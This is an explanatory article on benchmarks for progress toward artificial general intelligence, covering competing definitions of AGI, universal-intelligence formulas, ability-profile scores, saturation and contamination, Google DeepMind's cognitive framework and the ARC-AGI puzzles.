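# Benchmarks for progress toward artificial general intelligence, and the incentives behind them

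## What is an AGI benchmark?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the breadth and level of human ability. An AGI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to judge how close existing systems are to AGI. Researchers have proposed several, but none is generally accepted. This is partly because it is hard to set a fair test for a machine whose training data includes much of the public internet, and partly because people have used the term "AGI" to mean different things from the start.

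### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper on how new technologies might upset the military balance. Gubrud meant AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. They had to be able to replace people in running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle, but did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes this definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it sound more academic than the original.

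The term reached the AI field by another route. In 2001 or 2002 (accounts differ), Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI research under the working title "Real AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel (2011) recalled that he found this title too controversial and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and is now at Google DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel heard of Gubrud's paper only some years later. The new name usefully echoed the "g factor" in psychology, the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure, though Goertzel conceded that no real system would ever be totally general. The book's definition also differed from Gubrud's in that it required some self-understanding and autonomy, and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown to the system when it was built.

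For years, mainly a small community on the edge of computer science used the term AGI. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, September 2026) describes how its meaning shifted as business leaders took it up. Many people now use it for machines far above human level, but generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems that learn to predict text) were general but barely articulate. When OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September 2026, the company said that AGI might have arrived or be imminent. Some older definitions of AGI had been met several years earlier, while others include essential parts that are still missing.

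### Three kinds of definition

Current definitions differ mainly in whether they focus on work, learning or human psychology. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". François Chollet, then at Google, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and the amount of practice it gets. Other definitions are based on human psychology. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten mental abilities. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind likewise compare a system with a sample of adults on ten cognitive faculties.

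These definitions require different evidence. The economic definition requires data on which jobs AI systems can take over, which no exam provides. Chollet's requires tasks that nobody has prepared the system for, and a record of how much training it took to master them. A comparison with human abilities requires a broad set of tests and a group of people who have taken the same tests.

The same system can also count as AGI under one definition but not another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test one strong claim against five families of definition: that current generative AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under the family based on task performance. It failed under the psychometric and skill-acquisition families, and under the family that grades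 systems by depth and breadth of capability, such as Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI". There was too little labour data to judge it under the economic family. Aguilera Briones did the scoring without a second rater, so the overall pattern deserves more trust than any single result. The paper concludes that better AI will not necessarily end the dispute. That is probably right for systems with uneven abilities, but a system with no weaknesses would meet every definition that includes a test.

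### The parts of a benchmark

The word "benchmark" comes from land surveying, where a horizontal groove in a surface gave surveyors a fixed reference point for measuring heights, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025). In AI, a benchmark combines test data with a measure of performance that a community of researchers adopts as a common way to compare models.

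The test data consists of items, such as questions, puzzles or faulty programs to repair, which usually come with reference answers. A scoring rule turns the model's outputs into a number, most simply the percentage of items it gets right. If the answers are free text, a person or a second AI model has to judge them. Software called the harness presents the items to the model and sets the instructions it receives, the tools it can use, what it can store between steps and how many attempts it gets.

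A percentage score alone doesn't show how an AI system compares with people, so testers also need a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. Burnell and colleagues ask for a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working with the same instructions and tools as the AI system. Few benchmarks come near this standard. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) leaves human performance out of its definition of a worn-out benchmark because baselines are so often unavailable or inconsistently measured. Many benchmarks also have a held-out test set, which the makers keep from the public and from AI developers so that nobody can train a model on it.

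Any of these parts can change from one test to the next, so a score describes a whole testing arrangement and never the model alone. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, put this as an accounting identity. Without its subscripts it reads:

Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

Here Y is the score that a given model gets on a given date, and θ (theta) is the model's underlying ability on that date, which may be several abilities. The function h is the measuring instrument, which is one version of one benchmark. The protocol p consists of the prompts and the harness, r is the computing budget the model can spend on its answers, j is the judge or scoring procedure, and ε (epsilon) is random error. The equation is useful as a checklist, because anyone who sees a score rise and infers that θ rose has assumed that h, p, r and j stayed the same. Costa does not try to estimate the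 equation from data.

An invented example shows how much a score can depend on p. A benchmark has 200 puzzles, each with a few solved examples from which the solver must work out a hidden rule. In the first run, the harness gives the model one attempt per puzzle and no tools, and the model solves 80 puzzles, or 40%. In the second run, the harness lets the same model write a short program, check its rule against the solved examples, and try again if the check fails. The model solves the same 80 puzzles on its first attempt. The check finds a wrong rule in 60 of the other 120, and the model solves 40 of those on its second attempt, which raises its score to 120 out of 200, or 60%.

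Both runs have the same model, puzzles, scoring rule, date and compute limit. The 20-point gap is too large to be chance, since each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If people average 50% on these puzzles, one run supports the headline "AI falls short of humans" and the other supports "AI beats humans". Both scores are correct, but the second comparison is fair only if people could also check their rule with a program and try again.

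Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people use and because outsiders often cannot separate the parts. They accept that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Costa also cites evidence that the same answers can receive different scores when a different AI model marks them.

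### Saturation, contamination and construct validity

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. If five leading models all score between 94% and 95%, their order is mostly noise. Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with an index. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get R, then compute exp(−R²). The index is near 1 when the leaders are indistinguishable and near 0 when the test still separates them. If the leaders bunch together far below the maximum, they call it stagnation instead. For a test of 10,000 items with a best score of 95% and a fifth-best of 94%, the index is about 0.91, which they label "very high". If the fifth model scored 80%, the index would be practically zero.

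By this measure, nearly half of the 60 language benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined showed saturation. That figure depends on how the formula counts test items. It uses the square root of the number of items to keep very large test sets from dominating. Counting all 10,000 items in full would turn the same one-point gap into a clear separation. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the full count, the ranking of benchmarks by saturation hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band. The evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated is therefore firmer than the evidence about how many are saturated.

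Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies, in a model's training data. Suppose a competition problem and its solution appear on a web forum, and a developer later collects the page for training. The model may then give the right answer from memory, in which case its score is not evidence of whether it could have solved the problem. Held-out test sets, whose items are kept secret, are meant to prevent this. They are a weaker defence against saturation, because a model that has become more capable will do well on secret items too. Akhtar and colleagues found that private test sets gave little protection from saturation, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, too few for a firm conclusion.

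Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, explains that a model that does well on a test of "intelligence" is in some sense intelligent if the test has high construct validity, but that the score may be irrelevant or misleading if validity is low. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. The ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, was closer to the rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. A good BBQ score that a developer reports as evidence of fairness may therefore reflect the model's reasoning ability instead.

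### Why many high scores need not show generality

A person's skill at a particular task is good evidence of general ability, but Chollet's central argument is that a machine's is not. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and could have used the same capacity to learn much else. An engineer, however, can write chess knowledge into a program or train it on millions of games, and with enough of either can reach almost any level of skill. The program's play then largely reflects the engineer's intelligence. Chollet concludes that skill at a task proves intelligence only if the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range.

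Adding more tests does not necessarily solve this problem. If a developer has trained a model for each of fifty exams, high scores on all fifty reflect only that training. Musser reports an opposing view from Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who argues that predicting text is a special kind of task because doing it well requires so much knowledge of the world, and that the resulting models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Both sides treat success on unforeseen tasks as the real evidence of generality. They disagree about how much of a language model's success was unforeseen, and outsiders can rarely check because they do not know what went into the training.

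Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists use "general intelligence" to refer to the correlation between abilities, not the number of them. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Language models show the same pattern more strongly. Among 19 models with scores on five common benchmarks, a single underlying factor accounted for 90% of the variation, against 40–60% in typical studies of people. But later models beat earlier ones at nearly everything, developers train on overlapping text, and they tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Any of these could produce the correlation without a general ability. The factor also seems to have weakened. On a set of four benchmarks, its share of the variation fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived, although the later figure is based on only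 four models.

An average can also hide a gap. When Hendrycks and colleagues applied their ten-part definition in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% overall but zero on storing new long-term memories. A person who couldn't form memories would need constant care, even if they were well read. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore treats general intelligence as being consistently adequate across domains, so strength in mathematics cannot make up for an inability to form memories.

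A convincing test of generality would therefore need unfamiliar items, a stated harness and budget, human participants tested under matching conditions, and someone to write new items as models learn to solve the old ones. Such a test would be expensive, and the companies with the most money and the closest access to the models also sell those models. This leaves open who has reason to build such tests and report the results, how the lack of an accepted test affects the direction of research, and how much the public can infer about AI progress from existing benchmarks.

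## Which tests of general intelligence have been proposed?

The earliest proposed tests measure whether a machine can pass for a person or do something useful that people do, without defining intelligence. Later tests are based on a theory of intelligence, either a mathematical one that does not refer to people or a psychological one that draws on a century of mental testing.

### Conversation, coffee and jobs

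In Alan Turing's imitation game (1950), better known as the Turing test, human judges exchange typed messages with a computer and a person. The computer passes if the judges cannot reliably tell which is which. The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle objected that a machine could pass without real intelligence, for instance by looking up its replies in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter (2007) reply in *Universal Intelligence* that the same objection applies to most intelligence tests, since they measure only behaviour. Such a table would be too large to build in practice, and the computer scientist David Dowe proposed ruling it out by requiring the machine to hold a compressed representation of the subject matter.

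A more common complaint is that the game tests humanness rather than intelligence. A machine has to make typing errors and pretend to be slow at arithmetic, and the result depends on the judges. One judge mistook a human contestant for a machine because the judge thought nobody could know that much about Shakespeare. Matt Mahoney suggested replacing the conversation with text compression, which gives a number instead of a pass or a fail. When Legg and Hutter wrote, the best programs could compress English to about 1.5 bits per character. A program compresses text well if it predicts the next character well, so Mahoney's test resembles the task developers now train language models on.

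Other proposals test practical work instead of conversation. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, suggested that a machine should be able to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Any system without a body fails this test, so it measures robotics at least as much as intelligence. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, in which the score is the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions, which is a good reason not to define AGI by profit. This objection has little force against Nilsson's test, because a machine that could do most jobs would hardly be narrow. But the employment test would be hard to carry out, because it would require trials in hundreds of occupations.

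Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, drew up a shorter list for a bet about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. Their ten tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description. They also include writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. The AGI Society, which runs the field's annual conference, compared proposed tests in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) and said that success on eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality.

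*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a blog post from the consultancy Forrester, objects that several of these tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. The pass mark partly answers this objection, since a system can fail two of the ten tasks. But three of the tasks require work at the standard of a major prize, so a system must still meet that standard at least once to pass, and very few people ever do. Passing could therefore confirm that a system is AGI, but failing would be only weak evidence that it isn't.

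### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that did not depend on human abilities. They informally defined it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is anything it acts on. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action.

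"Universal Intelligence" (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the example of a game in which the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. A correct guess earns a dollar and a wrong one earns nothing. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. The agent can work out the goal from the rewards, so nobody has to explain the game, and the same framework can cover a person, a dog or a program that knows no language.

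The formal definition adds up an agent's performance over all possible environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the universal intelligence of an agent π. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1, and μ is one of these environments. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a fixed, idealised computer that Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.

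The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with each extra bit of complexity. An environment with a complexity of 5 bits has a weight of 1/32, while one with 15 bits has a weight of 1/32,768, about a thousandth as much. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments cannot all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Ordinary IQ tests also reward the use of Occam's razor. An examiner accepts 10 as the next number in the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 and marks 58 as wrong, even though a fourth-degree polynomial fits the four numbers and continues with 58.

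Under this definition, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, has very low intelligence because it gets a high reward in one fairly complex environment and almost nothing elsewhere. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, which always takes the action with the highest expected future reward, is at the top of the scale.

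No one can calculate Υ for a real system, because finding K(μ) would require checking whether any shorter program also describes μ. Some of those programs never finish, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that are merely slow. Legg and Hutter accept this and say that they have defined intelligence without providing a test of it. They compare intelligence to randomness, which also has a strict definition that nobody can fully check, so statisticians instead use tests that detect many kinds of regularity.

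*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises two objections to the definition that would remain even if the score could be computed. The first is that the score depends on the choice of reference machine. Legg and Hutter had already responded to this concern, arguing that switching machines changes the weights by at most a constant factor. They expected the choice to matter little for highly capable agents as long as the machine is simple, but they conceded that it can reverse the order of two agents and that they had no elegant solution. The second objection is that an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in simple environments, the few with a complexity below 100 bits, even though nearly all environments are more complex than that.

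*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) repeats a further criticism, that the weights track an environment's complexity rather than its difficulty. A very complex environment may still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter discuss this case and defend their choice on the grounds that an agent applying Occam's razor judges the complexity of its hypotheses, not how hard it would be to do well if they were true. This is a fair defence of the formula as a theory of rational learning, but it is less persuasive for a test, because an examiner needs hard items to tell strong candidates apart.

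### A version that testers can run

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, turned the idea into an "anytime" test. According to *An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011), such a test must work for any system, biological or artificial, whatever its speed or ability. The examiner must also be able to stop the test at any moment and get an estimate of the system's intelligence, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

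*Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) sets out several changes to Legg and Hutter's formula to turn it into a practical test. A finite set of environments replaces the infinite one, and the agent gets a limited number of turns in each. Its score in an environment is its average reward per turn, so that short and long sessions are comparable. The environments are balanced, meaning that an agent acting at random has an expected score of zero. They also remain sensitive to the agent's actions throughout, so that one early mistake cannot make its later actions irrelevant.

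The test also replaces Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that takes account of running time:

Kt(μ) = the smallest value of [length of p + log(slowest response time of p)], over all programs p that produce μ

If the shortest program for an environment is 20 bits long and never needs more than 1,024 computing steps to respond to an action, its complexity is 20 + log₂(1,024) = 30. Counting time makes complexity possible to calculate, because even a program that would run forever can be ruled out once its running time makes it more complex than the best one found so far. The examiner can then start with simple environments, move to more complex ones when the agent does well, and return to simpler ones when it does badly.

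*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) describes a related shortcut. The examiner draws environments at random, each with a probability proportional to its weight, so simpler ones are drawn more often. The plain average of the agent's scores then approximates Υ, because the draw has already applied the weights. The paper suggests using games as the environments, since they are easy to generate and score and are meaningful to people.

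Dowe, Hernández-Orallo and their colleagues tested a prototype on people and on Q-learning, a simple algorithm that learns by trial and error. The algorithm scored about as well as the people. Nobody believes that Q-learning has human-level intelligence, so the result is strong evidence against using the prototype to measure people and machines on the same scale. The researchers concluded that a test which works for humans or for machines separately may be useless for comparing them. Legg and Hutter had suspected that something like this might happen, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing what people see, hear and feel. Removing everything specifically human from a test makes it fair to machines, but also removes most of what people are good at. The idea of testing a system in unfamiliar interactive environments has lasted better than the scoring formula and is also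 the basis of ARC-AGI-3.

### Levels of AGI

Most later proposals measure systems against people. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", which grades systems by performance and generality. It has five levels of performance above a zero level for software without AI. An "emerging" system equals an unskilled person or does somewhat better. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everybody. Each level has a narrow and a general form. A chess engine is superhuman but narrow, while Morris and colleagues classed the chatbots of 2023 as emerging AGI.

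The grid makes it harder to confuse an outstanding system with a general one, but it is a way of reporting results and includes no tasks. Two examiners who chose different tasks could place the same model at different levels while both following its rules. Morris and colleagues left the choice of tasks to later work, some of which Google DeepMind has since done.

### Ten abilities and one score

Hendrycks and colleagues specify the tasks in their test, starting from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the model of human abilities behind most modern IQ tests. The theory comes from more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests by how closely people's scores on them correlate. It puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow abilities below those. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, weighted each at 10%, and count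 a total score of 100% as AGI.

| Ability | What the tasks require | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding long documents, composing, proofreading | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems, inferring hidden rules | 0% | 7% |
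| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from earlier sessions | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently without inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Recognising speech and rhythm, speaking naturally | 0% | 6% |
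| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The tasks are descriptions with examples rather than a fixed set of questions. To test memory storage, for instance, an examiner might ask the model to summarise the ending of a story it read the day before. Graders can use the best test material available at the time, so the scheme is hard to train for and slow to go out of date. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two graders can therefore reach different totals.

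Seven of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from on-the-spot reasoning, six from mathematics and six from hearing. Memory storage stayed at zero, and memory retrieval stayed at four out of ten because both models recalled facts easily but also made them up. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) thought that ordinary engineering could gain most of the points GPT-5 still lacked and that only memory storage needed a breakthrough. Khoja, who had worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028.

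Khoja and Hiscott also report a result that casts some doubt on the division into ten. Top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual puzzle test often used to measure reasoning, when they received the puzzles as text descriptions instead of images. Their low scores on the original version came mostly from weak vision. The profile can therefore count a single weakness in vision as a second weakness in reasoning.

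The choice of abilities is also open to dispute. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities from a standard list of sixteen, which includes smell, touch and the sense of movement. Their reason is that they want to measure a mind and not the quality of its sensors and limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) takes the opposite view and gives sensorimotor ability half the weight in its own generality score:

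G = 0.5 × (average of the cognitive scores) + 0.5 × (sensorimotor score)

Each score can be 0, 0.5 or 1. A system that reasoned perfectly but had no body would get 0.5, the same as a system that could move and sense perfectly but could not reason. Few people would call those two equally general, which suggests that half the weight is too much for moving and sensing. But there is no agreed way to choose the right weight, and weighting ten mental abilities equally is also a convention.

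### What an average hides

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that under equal weighting, a system that scores 90% on speed earns nine points toward its total even if it can't retain anything from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated this objection and recommend publishing the whole profile. In practice, people repeat the total, so the way it is calculated matters.

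*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on the n abilities, and p determines how far a strength can make up for a weakness. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary (arithmetic) mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores. When p is −1, it is the harmonic mean, in which strengths make up for weaknesses even less. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

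A hypothetical system that scores 100% on eight abilities and 0% on the other two has an arithmetic mean of 80%, which makes it seem most of the way to AGI. Its geometric mean is 0%, because the product of its scores is zero. The generalized mean with p = 0.5, halfway between the arithmetic mean (p = 1) and the geometric mean (p = 0), is 64%.

Since no value of p is obviously correct, the paper averages the results for all values from −1 to 1. This gives GPT-4 a coherence score of 7% and GPT-5 a score of 24%, while their arithmetic means in the same paper are 27% and 58% (Hendrycks and colleagues reported 57% for GPT-5). The hypothetical system would have a coherence score of about 27%, hardly better than GPT-5's, although its arithmetic mean is more than 20 points higher. The measure also changes which improvements look worthwhile, since raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0% to 30%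 would add only three points to its arithmetic mean, but the paper calculates that it would raise the coherence score substantially.

The principle is sound, but the numbers depend heavily on how zeros are handled. A single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero, so the paper replaces zeros with a tiny positive value. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% only because of that value. With a floor of 1%, it would be about 39%.

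The result also depends on how finely one divides the abilities. The standard list of sixteen treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, which Hendrycks and colleagues split in two. Merging the two gives GPT-5 a score of 20% on the combined ability and leaves it with no zeros. Its geometric mean over the nine abilities then rises from zero to 54%, close to its arithmetic mean of 61%. The arithmetic mean changes by only four points, so using the geometric mean requires a much better justification for where one ability ends and the next begins.

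Setting a threshold for every ability avoids these calculations. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a scale on which a system reaches a level only if its worst test result in each family of abilities meets the threshold for that level. The scale is easy to understand, but someone still has to set the thresholds.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

The framework that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 sets its thresholds by testing people. It names ten faculties. Eight of them are building blocks:

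- perception, which is taking in information from the senses or from text
- generation, which is producing speech, text, movements or computer commands
- attention, which is focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions
- learning, which is acquiring new knowledge and skills
- memory, which is keeping information over time
- reasoning, which is drawing valid conclusions
- metacognition, which is knowing and controlling one's own thinking
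- executive functions, which include planning, holding back an impulse and switching between approaches

The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want testers to measure it throughout. They treat creativity, willingness to take risks and alignment with human values as separate matters.

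The protocol has three stages. Testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate that faculty, vary in format and in how hard people find them, and stay secret until the test. An independent third party should check the tasks and the results. Testers then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to the baseline sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Burnell and colleagues chose this level of education because many real situations require knowledge that people acquire by growing up and going to school.

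In the last stage, testers calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. If it beats 700 out of 1,000 participants on reasoning, it is at the 70th percentile. The ten percentiles make up its cognitive profile. A system below the median on any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to beat the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate.

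Most people would not score above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would. They are related, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, only one person in eleven would. A system could therefore fall short of this standard and still have a better all-round profile than most of the sample. "Human-level" here means something like having no weaknesses, which is a reasonable target for AGI but does not describe the typical adult.

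Burnell and colleagues chose to test whole systems, including tools, but a system that can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge is being tested on searching, not memory. They therefore decide task by task which tools to allow, and give the human participants the same ones. Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter. They regard search tools and very long inputs as "capability contortions" that use a strength to cover up a weakness, and they do not count a long input as memory storage. The same assistant could therefore be rated as having a good memory under one scheme and none under the other. Burnell and colleagues' approach is better for deciding whether to use the assistant, while Hendrycks and colleagues' is better for researchers who want to know what the model still lacks.

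One objection to the framework is that it uses human psychology to describe machine intelligence. Burnell and colleagues largely accept this. They acknowledge that some human faculties may be irrelevant to AI systems, and that AI systems already have abilities people lack, such as taking in text without seeing it. They reply that their list covers what a system can do, not how it does it, that people are the natural reference point, and that the list is a first version. They also admit that researchers have yet to show how a weakness in a given faculty affects performance in real use.

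The framework is still a plan, and the profiles in the paper are invented examples. Burnell and colleagues found useful tests for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but large gaps for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests are public and therefore open to contamination. Google DeepMind has since held a contest to build the missing tests. The gap in learning is the most awkward, because the ability to learn new things is central to Chollet's definition of intelligence and to the definition in the book that gave the field its name.

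### Why the proposals disagree

These proposals differ in what they are meant to measure. Legg and Hutter measure the ability to collect reward, Nilsson the ability to do jobs, and Hendrycks and colleagues the abilities that psychologists have found in people. Experiments can't show which of these is the real meaning of intelligence, but they could show whether one of them predicts something people care about, such as how a system will cope with unfamiliar work. Most of these tests have too few results for anyone to check this.

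The tests also compare machines with different groups of people. Turing's test uses an ordinary conversational partner, *Levels of AGI* uses skilled adults, and the 2026 framework uses adults in general. Most adults cannot write a legal brief, so a model that wrote a mediocre one would rank near the top of a general sample but perhaps in the bottom half of a group of lawyers. A claim that a model has reached the 90th percentile therefore means little unless it names the comparison group.

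Finally, the tests differ in how far strengths can offset weaknesses. The hypothetical system with eight perfect abilities and two missing ones would score 80% under the ordinary average and zero under the geometric mean. It would fail Burnell and colleagues' requirement to be above the median on everything, but would pass if Marcus and Brundage's pass mark of eight out of ten were applied to its abilities. All four results are based on the same facts about the system, so more accurate measurement would not resolve the differences.

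Because of this, people could disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI when OpenAI released it in September 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally thought AGI was here, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that it had arrived. Neither gave a definition or a test. A week after the release, the AGI Society published a table that compared Astra's results with the tests researchers had proposed over the decades, from the imitation game to Levels of AGI.

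Most of the available results came from recent benchmarks. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which tests professional work. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to everyday office processes. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the announcements, concludes that Astra excels at tasks with clear rules and checkable answers but often fails at long tasks with vague goals. That may well be right, but the percentages come from different scales, and without human scores on the same tasks we can't tell whether 41.4% is poor.

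Results on the older proposals were scarcer. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which asks whether a machine can create something that its designers cannot explain, the AGI Society's table has only evidence from earlier GPT models. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. The AGI Society also warned against adding up the achievements of different systems. For example, a stronger, unreleased OpenAI model found the company's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but Astra only helped to formalise and verify it, so only that work is evidence of Astra's abilities.

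More testing would fill in some of the table but would not settle which proposed test matters most. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said in ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* (2026) that there will probably never be a single test for AGI, because the "G" stands for "general". ARC-AGI-3, which featured more in the argument over Astra than any other proposal in the table, measures only one specific part of AGI, according to Walsh.

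## What happened when ARC-AGI was put to frontier models?

Chollet built the first ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019 to test his definition of intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that he and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded in 2024, has since added two more. Frontier models did badly on each version at first and later scored close to the maximum. This took more than five years for the first version and less than six months for the third.

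### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet defines intelligence by comparing the skill a system reaches with what it knows before it meets the task (its priors) and the practice it then gets (its experience).

Suppose two people play an unfamiliar card game equally well after one evening. If only the first has played similar games for years, the second has shown more intelligence in Chollet's sense. The same is true if neither has played similar games but the second needs ten rounds to reach that level and the first needs a hundred. The same level of skill also shows more intelligence when the test situations differ more from those met in practice.

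A test of this kind has to control what the test-taker already knows and how much it can practise. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains how the first benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, is designed to control both. Its puzzles require no language or facts, only "Core Knowledge", such as the idea of an object or simple counting, which children typically have before the age of four. Every puzzle follows a different rule, so practice on one should not help much with the next.

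An ARC-AGI puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three, and one or more test grids. In each pair, a hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and draw the output for each test grid. Grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours.

Here is an invented example. In the first pair, the input shows a closed grey box with one red cell inside, and in the output the whole inside of the box is red. In the second pair, a larger box contains a blue cell, and its inside turns blue. These two pairs suggest the rule "fill the box with the colour of the cell". In the third pair, the box has a gap in its wall and a green cell inside, and nothing changes, so the rule must be "fill the box only if it is closed". The test grid has a closed box with a yellow cell and an open box with a red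 one, so the correct output fills the closed box with yellow and leaves the open box unchanged.

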